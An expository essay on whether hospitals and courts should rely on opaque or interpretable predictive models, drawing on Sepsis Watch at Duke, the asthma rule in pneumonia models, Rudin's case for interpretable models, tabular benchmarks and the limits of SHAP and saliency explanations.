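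The team offered evidence and named the people responsible instead of providing explanations. It trained the model on Duke's own records and tested it on later patients, and the model reached an AUC of 0.94 for emergency visits in 2018. The team then ran the system silently for three months before any nurse made a call. Staff received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a drug label, stating that the model was not interpretable and should not be used in intensive care without further evaluation. The sheet also covered when to stop using the model. The team registered a clinical trial in advance and discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets. It also set up an outside safety board, although the chief nursing officer sat on it.

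Kroll asks for much of this when he says that people should be able to find out how anyone knows a system works. Later evidence supports the emphasis on local testing. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, where the AUC of one commercial model ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It also reports many false alarms and recommends that each institution validate the model on its own patients.

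The nurses then had to make the system work. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish followed the project from its development. In *Repairing Innovation*, she and Watkins call the nurses' contribution "repair work" because the nurses had to mend established ways of working that the new tool had broken. Nurses were now phoning senior doctors they had often never met to suggest a diagnosis. According to the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, some doctors demanded to know why the algorithm had flagged a patient, and the nurse Dina Sarro had no good answer.

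So the nurses started reading the patient's chart before they called, which let them tell the doctor about a cough, a high lab value or an antibiotic already ordered. The designers had not planned this step. Like the lung specialists, the nurses checked an unexplained output against evidence the hospital already had. This also gave the doctor reasons for a decision, even though nobody could explain the model's output. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions must be explainable even if model outputs are not, and that linking the two takes a lot of work.

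That work was manageable at Duke partly because there were few alerts. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the pilot averaged 14 patients a day who met the criteria for sepsis and 7 at high risk. The developers had chosen a threshold at which about 20% of high-risk alerts would be correct, so perhaps one or two of those seven would develop sepsis. A nurse can read 21 charts in a day and discard the false alarms, but could not do the same for several hundred.

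The nurses' tactics may also have delayed some warnings. Hao (2023), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, reports that the nurses decided to call doctors once a day about several high-risk patients, at a time when the doctors were least busy. But the model predicts sepsis within the next four hours, so if the nurses kept strictly to this schedule, some warnings must have arrived after most of the useful time had passed.

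### What the people on the ward could not check

Reading a patient's chart can show whether one alert makes sense, but not whether the model has a systematic flaw. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency doctors who worked with the Sepsis Watch model. Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to judge its validity. The nurses praised its accuracy, but the doctors were less impressed, and one described every phone call as "completely disruptive to workflow".

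Another doctor had noticed that whenever he ordered blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, he would get a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later. If he was right, the model's alerts partly reflected his own suspicion. Another sepsis tool seems to have had a similar problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

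The Duke doctor may still have been wrong. Elish found that staff invented explanations of the model, some of them false. One nurse thought it searched the record for keywords, which it doesn't do. Nobody on the ward could have tested the doctor's explanation, but the developers could have removed the orders for blood cultures and measured the AUC again. Checking individual outputs therefore can't replace testing the whole model, though a reviewer's theory about the model can suggest what to test.

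Reviewers also tend to see a model's false alarms but not the cases it misses. A nurse who checks red cards will find patients who do not have sepsis, but has no similar prompt to look for septic patients the model missed. One doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that at least two of his patients had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. At Urbanside, the lung specialists read the whole scan before they saw any circles, so they had a chance to find what the tool missed. This requires a full human reading of every case, which a hospital that buys a model to save time will be tempted to drop.

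### Courts and newsrooms

The sociologist Angèle Christin compared how people working in journalism and criminal justice respond to algorithms. Stanford University's *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) describes her fieldwork in five newsrooms and four criminal courts. She studied the newsrooms, three in Paris and two in New York, between 2011 and 2015, and the courts, three in the United States and one in France, starting in 2015. She interviewed reporters, editors, judges, lawyers and probation officers.

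Newsroom managers installed software that tracked how many people read each article and for how long, and they encouraged writers to follow the figures. Some writers avoided the software on principle. In the courts, risk scores estimated whether a defendant would reoffend or fail to return for trial, but many judges and prosecutors did not use them. Managers in both fields described their organisations as modern and data-driven, while their staff found similar ways to limit how much the numbers affected their work.

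Other studies of American courts have found much the same. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) draws on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, where judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk score for sentencing and called it "useless" and "boring". In Kentucky, where nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, a risk tool changed their decisions at first, but more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020).

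Researchers disagree about the reasons. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites Christin's finding that legal professionals feared the tools would monitor their performance and limit their discretion. *Ghosting the Machine* blames what happened in Pennsylvania on the way the organisations worked, and argues that neither distrust nor anxiety about automation can account for it. Both explanations could be true in different courts.

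A judge may also use a score only when it is convenient. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they invoked scores selectively, including to justify punitive decisions. Citing a score this way shields the judge from criticism. A count of how often decisions agree with scores would suggest that the judge follows the tool, although the judge might have made the same decisions without it.

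A judge can't check a model's prediction that a defendant will commit a crime in the way that a radiologist can check a scan for a nodule the model has circled. The judge can check the criminal record behind the score, and perhaps the arithmetic. If the judge then detains the defendant, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

Opacity explains only part of this neglect. Staff distrusted some of the scores because private companies had made them, which Burrell would class as opacity through secrecy. But many risk scores used in courts are short sums of points that a judge could work out on paper, and the journalists Christin studied ignored simple reader counts. Replacing an opaque model with a readable one may therefore do little to change how people use the output.

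### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Professionals sometimes step in when the usual response to an alert would be unsafe. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes an elderly woman who arrived at a Nevada emergency department with very low blood pressure and set off a sepsis alert. The usual response includes intravenous fluid, but she was on dialysis and her kidneys could not clear it, so a clinician intervened. The clinician knew a relevant fact, could see at once why it mattered, and had the standing to object.

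Such stories do not show how often reviewers succeed, and the studies above suggest that a project should not assume they will. Staff who often overrule a model are not necessarily catching its mistakes. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers for 100 patients and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer overrules 20 answers, of which 6 were wrong and 14 were right. The reviewer has corrected more than half of the model's errors but added 14 new ones, so the total has risen from 10 to 18. Reviewers can also defer to a model when their own judgment is right. The WIRED article mentions a study in which software for classifying moles led experienced doctors to abandon some correct diagnoses.

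Large language models make checking harder because one answer can contain many claims. If a model drafts a discharge letter with twenty statements about a patient, the doctor may have to look up all twenty. If this takes longer than writing the letter, the doctor will probably start to skim.

Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) quotes an account of two experiments on diagnosis. In the first, doctors who used ChatGPT did no better than doctors who didn't, although ChatGPT alone was more accurate than the doctors. In the second, the researchers told some doctors to read the chatbot's opinion first and others to give it their working diagnosis and ask for a second opinion. Both groups became more accurate, which suggests that instructions can improve how people use an opaque model. But the experiments used set cases, without the queues and interruptions that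 shaped behaviour at Urbanside and Duke, so a hospital would need to observe its own staff before relying on the result.

A hospital could cheaply test how well its staff review a model's outputs before buying the model. It would give them a batch of outputs during an ordinary shift, including some it knows are wrong, and record how long each check takes, how many wrong outputs they catch and how many right ones they reject. If they do well, the hospital can count their review as part of the case for the model. If they accept the outputs uncritically, the hospital should judge the model as though it acted alone, which calls for much stronger evidence of safety. If they ignore the model, the hospital has little reason to buy it, however high its AUC.

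### Whether patients were better off

Studies of how people work can explain why a tool goes unused or who makes it usable, but they seldom show whether decisions improved. Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether the lung specialists' careful use of their tool led to better treatment, or whether the breast specialists were wrong to dismiss theirs. In one breast case, a doctor recalled a patient because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the area benign after further images. The tool may have been right, but only the patient's health over the following years could confirm it.

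The evidence from Duke has the same problem. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built Sepsis Watch, reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with a set of steps that staff should complete within three hours. This measures what staff did, not how many patients survived. Hao mentions a dramatic fall in deaths, but relies on anecdotal evidence from managers and clinicians, with trial results still to come. Even if the fall were confirmed, it would be unclear how much the model contributed. According to Royer's summary of *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins raise the possibility that the nurses' calls themselves may have helped by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. A hospital could test this by having nurses make the same number of calls using a simple points score and comparing the results.

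Other sepsis models have better outcome data. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,217 patients treated before and after two San Diego emergency departments introduced a deep learning alert for nurses. Physician's Weekly reports that the hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. This would be a large benefit if the alert caused it. But the study ran from January 2021 to April 2023, when the pandemic was changing both the patients and their care, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate those changes from the alert's effect.

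Only three of the 11 studies of sepsis alerts reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* looked at real-world clinical outcomes. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. Randomisation makes it more likely that the alert caused the difference, but faster antibiotics do not by themselves show that more patients survived.

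## Would an interpretable model do as well?

When staff cannot check an opaque model's outputs, a project may do better with a model that people can read, provided it doesn't lose too much accuracy. The loss depends mainly on the kind of data. In the pneumonia research of the 1990s, it was large on one of two sets of patient records and small on the other.

### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues report that, on the first set, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression reached 0.77. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, like the three-weight model of hospital stays, and converts the total into a probability. On the other set, the network was ahead by about 0.02. The researchers still judged the network too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

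Their worry began with another method they were testing, which learned if-then rules from the records. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that scored asthmatics as low-risk could have led hospitals to send them home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

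Logistic regression had this error too, as a negative weight on asthma, and the researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have removed the asthma feature or retrained the network without asthmatic patients, but the network might also have learned other patterns that they could not see. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. With logistic regression, a doctor could read through the weights, change the one for asthma to zero or a positive number, and go on to the next.

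The researchers found the asthma pattern only because they had fitted a readable model to the same records. A team that intends to use an opaque model can, with little extra work, fit a readable one to the same data and look for patterns that would be dangerous to act on.

### Additive models

Logistic regression treats a number such as age as a straight line, so ten more years add the same amount to the risk score at 30 as at 80. The researchers got around this by having medical experts cut age and other measurements into ranges. A generalized additive model learns a separate curve for each feature instead. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also allows for pairs of features:

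g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. The baseline score is b₀. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid that gives the points for a pair, such as age and cancer. The computer adds the patient's points to the baseline and converts the total back to a probability.

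A baseline score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. On the curves that Caruana and colleagues published, being 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If nothing else about the patient affects the score, the total is −0.85, a risk of 30%. Suppose the patient also has asthma, and the asthma term subtracts 0.3 (an invented figure). The predicted risk falls to 24%. A doctor who sees this can set the term to zero, which restores the 30%, or change it to +0.3, which gives 37%.

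The training procedure centres each curve so that its points average zero across the training patients. Deleting a term therefore does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and one for each of ten pairs of features that the computer selected from 1,035 possible pairs. Reading the terms revealed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, as asthma did. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive treatment explained these patterns too. The researchers on the original project in the 1990s had not noticed either one. If the suspicion is correct, they were right to fear that there were other misleading patterns like the asthma rule.

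The curve for heart rate also looked strange. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Whoever prepared the data had entered normal rates as 0.

Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, random forests (which average many decision trees) 0.846, and the additive model with pairs 0.858. The additive model, which is readable, was the most accurate in the comparison. It was also about level with the neural network, if the network's old lead of 0.02 over logistic regression is a fair guide. But the network's lead had always been small on these records. The paper does not report an additive model for the first set, where logistic regression had trailed by 0.09, so it does not show that an additive model would have closed the larger gap.

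The same paper applied the method to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The additive model's AUC of 0.783 was practically identical to that of the best opaque model. But it had 4,456 terms, and the paper examines only the top six for each of three patients. A patient's top six terms can explain that patient's prediction, but a search for hidden flaws would have to cover all 4,456. At ten minutes a term, that would take one clinician more than 700 hours, compared with about nine hours for the 56 terms of the pneumonia model.

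### Rudin's rule

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, suggests a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. The seller of an opaque model would have to check that no such alternative existed. Her weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy the opaque model adds, if any, and sellers would have to try interpretable methods at least once.

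One of her examples is the COMPAS court score, which takes more than 130 inputs. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that made errors at similar rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if published. Its length still matters. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 of them has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. (Equal error rates don't show that either tool is good enough to influence who goes to jail.)

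Rudin also describes a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and interpretable models performed no worse than the others. She writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model. Her experience is in healthcare, criminal justice, electricity supply and finance, where the data are often tables of meaningful facts.

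### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin begins her explanation by observing that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers call the near-equal models the Rashomon set.

Limited data are one reason the set of about equally accurate models can be large. If a model is right about 850 of 1,000 test patients, chance alone could easily have moved that figure by ten either way, so the team has little reason to prefer it to a model that is right about 845. Thousands of other models may fall within that margin. Rudin argues that if these models are numerous and varied enough, a simple one is probably among them. For example, if a wiggly curve of risk against age predicts well, any curve close to it will predict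 almost as well, and some of those curves will be smooth if "close" is defined loosely enough.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives assumptions under which a team can prove that a simpler good model exists before looking for it. The paper measures the Rashomon set, the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, as a share of all models of a given type. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calculated this share for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex.

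In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) links the argument to noise, meaning that two cases with identical records can have different outcomes. Two pneumonia patients with the same 46 features may fare differently, and no model can predict that difference. Noise makes complex models fit accidents in the training data, so people who test their models properly end up using simpler types. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate in images and language, where a more complex model can keep improving because, for example, a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She also claims, more boldly, that neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems because they can't.

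The argument implies that a good simple model is likely to exist under certain conditions, but it doesn't guarantee one for a particular hospital's records. It also depends on simple models being able to imitate the complex ones closely. Comparing simple and complex models on real data is a better test.

### Tables of data

For tabular data, the usual opaque choice has been boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The usual interpretable alternative is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a form of additive model. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared recent additive models with other models, and a later review describes its results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off.

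Since then, developers have introduced another kind of opaque model, the tabular foundation model. It is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. A user gives it a new table in which some outcomes are known, and it predicts the missing ones without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared both kinds of opaque model with interpretable ones on four collections of classification problems. The table gives the average percentage of cases each model got right.

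| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| EBM (interpretable) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees (opaque) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TabICLv2, foundation model (opaque) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The gap between the additive model and boosted trees is close to zero on two collections, about one point on another and two on TALENT. The gap between the additive model and the foundation model ranges from 1.4 to 5.1 points, or 14 to 51 extra mistakes per 1,000 cases. That difference may matter in a hospital, even though it is small for a benchmark. Logistic regression does much worse than the additive model on every collection, so a team that tries only logistic regression will greatly overestimate how much accuracy it must give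 up for interpretability.

The gap is wider when the model predicts an amount, such as days in hospital, than when it predicts a category. Across 119 such datasets, the EBM's typical error was 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than the foundation model's. Eisenberg and colleagues trained every model on at most 1,600 rows, so the gaps could be different for a hospital with 100,000 records.

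A public leaderboard shows a similar pattern. For each dataset, it reports the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's. In *TabArena* (2025), this gap averaged 14.4% for the strongest EBM entry and 8.3% for a leading set of boosted trees. By November 2026, when *TabAbax* (2026) reproduced the leaderboard with 99 methods on 51 datasets, the gaps were 20.6% and 17.1%, compared with 4.4% for the top foundation model. If error is 1 minus the AUC, a 20% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92. The EBM has stayed fairly close to boosted trees, but both have fallen further behind the best method.

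These results weaken Rudin's claim that complex networks cannot do better on noisy problems, since ordinary tables of customer and patient data are usually noisy in her sense. They don't refute her rule, because it applies case by case and average results are weak evidence about any one hospital's data.

The advantage of foundation models also shrinks under distribution shift, when the test cases come from a later period or from a group absent from training, such as a new hospital. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, which makes foundation models, says that they have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. But it also reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best on the full set of problems with distribution shift. In the table above, the EBM came closest to the foundation model on BeyondArena, which includes such problems.

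Some researchers try to make a foundation model partly readable. Eisenberg and colleagues use a foundation model to find past cases similar to the new case, then make the prediction with a simple weighted sum of features. Their method trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average. A reader can check the final sum but not why the network treated those cases as similar, and a feature with a weight of zero may still have affected which cases it picked. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) make each prediction a visible weighted average of past outcomes, and report accuracy on a par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. When Eisenberg and colleagues tested that approach, it trailed TabICLv2 by between half a point and almost five points. Neither method is fully interpretable, because its predictions still depend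 partly on a network that nobody has interpreted.

### Images and text

A radiologist couldn't interpret an additive model fitted to X-ray pixels, because the weight on a single pixel would mean nothing to them. Rudin recommends prototype networks instead. During training, a prototype network selects parts of training images as typical examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow species. It classifies a new image by scoring how closely parts of the image resemble these prototypes and adding up the scores, and it can display the matching patches side by side. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

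Prototypes could have helped with the X-ray network that learned to recognise hospitals, since one showing a corner label instead of a lung would immediately have looked wrong. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) finds many prototype networks of nearly equal accuracy, so that users can pick one whose prototypes make sense to them. But layers that nobody has interpreted still compute the resemblance between an image and a prototype. A radiologist can see that the network matched one shadow to another, but has to guess what it found similar about them. For images, then, a partly interpretable model may lose little accuracy, but a fully interpretable one is not a serious competitor.

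The gap is even larger for text. In the most promising work, researchers train language models in which most weights are zero. At each stage of training, they keep only the largest weights in each part of the network. They then look for circuits, the small groups of connections that carry out one task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can also explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

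However, removing more weights makes a model worse at its job as well as easier to read, although making the model larger partly offsets this. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such research, it remains hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training them takes substantially more computing power. Leading language models have many billions of weights, so a hospital that wants software to write discharge letters has no interpretable model to choose.

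A project can sometimes change the task so that an interpretable model can do it. Several of the 46 pneumonia features were findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around it, that had already been recorded as plain facts. If a radiologist reads the X-ray and records the findings, an interpretable model can use them. A hospital could also have a neural network detect the findings and feed them to the interpretable model. Only the detection step would then be opaque, and a radiologist could check it against the image, as the lung specialists did with their circles.

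### Readable models can mislead

Someone can read a model and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) urge restraint in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use, mainly because equally accurate models can support different explanations.

An interpretable model can mislead its readers when features move together. Suppose two blood tests always rise and fall together, and high readings on both should add 0.5 to the risk score. One model might give 0.5 to the first test and nothing to the second. Another might give 1.5 to the first and −1.0 to the second. Their predictions are identical, but a doctor who reads the second model will think that a high result on the second test protects patients. If the doctor tries to correct the model by setting that term to zero, every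 patient with high readings gets a score one point too high.

Zhang and colleagues showed a milder version of this with artificial data, where they knew which features directly produced the outcome. A model that used those features had an average error of 0.528. When they replaced one of them with a feature that had only an indirect effect, the error was 0.539. That difference is within the variation between training runs, so nobody could have told from the errors which model used the right features.

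This also complicates the asthma repair. The pneumonia records included wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often go with asthma. Setting the asthma term to zero removes the points for asthma itself, but the related terms might still contain part of the same misleading pattern. A careful team would therefore check the edited model's predictions for asthmatic patients as well as the curve.

Caruana and colleagues give a similar warning about cause and effect. Their curve for age jumps at 67 and 86. They wonder whether retirement explains the first jump and whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they say either jump could be an accident of the data. People who can read the curve can spot dangerous patterns, but they can also invent convincing reasons for meaningless ones.

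In another test with artificial data, Eisenberg and colleagues knew which features had determined each outcome. The EBM's scores identified those features less well than a common type of post-hoc explanation applied to a foundation model. The relevant features changed from case to case, and additive models are poorly suited to that, so the result doesn't show that reading a model directly is useless in general. An EBM's scores describe its own calculation exactly, but they may poorly reflect what determines outcomes in the world.

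### The cost of finding a good one

The best interpretable model can be hard to find. For the kind of rules that CORELS produces, Rudin asks the computer to minimise

(share of training cases wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where size is, for example, the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The formula is simple, but the number of possible rule lists is so huge that a laptop checking them one by one might not finish before the end of the universe. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. People working by hand do much worse: one of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months trying to build a points score by adding and removing items.

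*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports that listing all the good small decision trees for a dataset still takes immense memory and time, and offers a much faster method that usually recovers almost all of them. With such a list, a doctor could choose among equally accurate models and see where they disagree about the same patient.

A team also cannot tell in advance which interpretable method to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall, but for classification most of the others performed so similarly that no measured property of a dataset reliably predicted which would do best, and the methods that produce only very small models took significantly longer to train. So the team has to try several methods, and it needs someone who knows how to use them.

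Computing time is a weak reason not to build an interpretable model in a high-stakes project. Expert time is scarcer, and experts must define meaningful features, read the results and argue about them. Rudin replies that this time costs less than a flawed model and can lead to better predictions. In her work predicting electrical failures under New York's streets, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Engineers who could read the models found mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions, and correcting those improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm. Benchmark comparisons don't measure this benefit, because nobody revises the data after reading a model.

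### When the gap is large

Rudin's rule forbids an opaque model only when an interpretable one performs equally well. If the interpretable model is clearly worse, the team may choose either. The rule would have allowed the neural network on the first set of pneumonia records, where no interpretable model then available performed nearly as well. The researchers applied a stricter standard and chose a model they could read, even though its AUC was 0.09 lower.

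The team should judge "equally well" carefully even when the gap in scores is small. The asthmatics in the old records did die less often, so a model that exploits this pattern will score better on those records than one that a doctor has corrected. A team that applied the rule mechanically could treat the corrected model as inferior and accept the opaque one because of the flaw that makes it dangerous. The team should compare the models before making such corrections, or leave the affected patients out of the comparison.

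A large gap between the opaque and interpretable models may also mean that the team hasn't searched well enough for a good interpretable one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, then moving to an additive one, and carefully measuring how much each step improves performance. An opaque model is a useful benchmark even if nobody intends to deploy it. If it does much better, the team can find the patients on whom the two models disagree, ask a clinician what the interpretable model is missing, and add a feature or a pair of features.

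If the gap remains after this, both on the hospital's own patients and on patients from another hospital, the opaque model is probably using a real pattern that the readable one cannot express. Choosing the readable model would mean accepting avoidable errors, which the hospital would have to weigh against the flaws nobody can see in the opaque one. A team should expect a lasting gap nearly every time with scans or free text, but only occasionally with a table of a few dozen clinical facts, where it should be suspicious of a supplier who has never tried an additive model.

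## Are explanations of an opaque model enough?

A team may end up with an opaque model because no interpretable model performed nearly as well on its scans or free text. The supplier will often say that the model comes with explanations. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has computed its output. Developers want them to reveal flaws in the model, while the person affected by a decision wants to know the reasons for it.

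An explanation can do one of these jobs and fail at the other. A bank may truthfully write to an applicant that it refused the loan because of high debts, but a developer could read ten thousand such letters without noticing that the model behaves absurdly for a rare kind of borrower.

### An attribution worked by hand

Many post-hoc methods produce a feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its input features. SHAP, one of the most popular, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

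Suppose a neural network, A, exactly predicts how long the four pneumonia patients stayed in hospital (2, 4, 6 and 12 days). Another network, B, has learned something different.

| Other illnesses | Fast breathing | Days predicted by A | Days predicted by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | no | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | yes | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | yes | 12 | 12 |

To explain A's prediction of 12 days for the last patient, the method needs four numbers:

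1. With neither feature fixed, the average prediction is (2 + 4 + 6 + 12) / 4 = 6 days. This is the baseline.
2. With only the two illnesses fixed, the average over both kinds of breathing is (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 days.
3. With only fast breathing fixed, the average over both illness counts is (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 days.
4. With both features fixed, the prediction is 12 days.

The illnesses add 2 days if they come first (8 − 6) and 3 if they come after fast breathing (12 − 9), so their Shapley value is the average, 2.5 days. Fast breathing adds 3 days if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3.5. The two values add up to 6, the gap between the prediction and the baseline.

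Each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. The 46 features in the pneumonia records have about 70 trillion, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

The values also depend on the comparison. If the comparison is with a patient who has normal breathing and no other illness, the illnesses get 4 days and fast breathing gets 6. If it is with a patient who breathes fast but has no other illness, the illnesses get all 6 days and fast breathing gets none. Both explanations are correct for their own comparison, but a patient who receives only one won't know which comparison it uses.

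Applying the same steps to network B gives the same baseline and the same values for the last patient, 2.5 and 3.5. But among patients who breathe normally, having two other illnesses lengthens the predicted stay by 2 days in A and shortens it by 4 in B. B has a dangerous pattern, similar to the asthma rule, yet its explanation for this patient is identical to the one from A, the sound network. The attribution also doesn't describe how this patient's prediction would change without the illnesses, since it would fall by 6 days in A and 8 in B rather than by the attributed 2.5.

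A developer who also looked at the second patient's explanation would get a clue, because the illnesses have a value of −0.5 in B and +1.5 in A. Attributions for many patients are therefore more useful for finding flaws than an attribution for one, but a value of −0.5 is a faint sign of a four-day error.

An attribution only approximates the model because it reduces the model's behaviour to one number per feature. Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations in general because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its user seldom knows which ones.

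### What attributions can prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

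Suppose a user wants to know from an attribution whether a model has some behaviour, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan. The user's test has a sensitivity, which is the chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and a specificity, which is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. In the worst case over all the models that a moderately flexible network could represent,

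specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so a user who relies on the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than chance. The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but differ in exactly the behaviour in question. A and B are a cruder example of such a pair.

Real training may not produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several real datasets. They compared the attributions for 20 cases with what happened when they changed the features directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at which direction of change would raise the output and whether the network was sensitive to a feature at all. Some simpler methods did better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

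Most attribution methods correctly identify how a linear model behaves, so they work best on the models that least need explaining. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with the relevant feature changed. Running network B on patients with normal breathing, with and without other illnesses, would immediately reveal its flaw. But this approach requires a specific question, and the researchers of the 1990s were worried about patterns they hadn't thought to ask about.

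### Heatmaps of a network that has forgotten everything

For images, similar methods colour the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these heatmaps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and redrawing the heatmap at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

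Two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their heatmaps did not change, however much of the network the researchers destroyed. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without learning from data. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph and might well have thought the explanation was fine.

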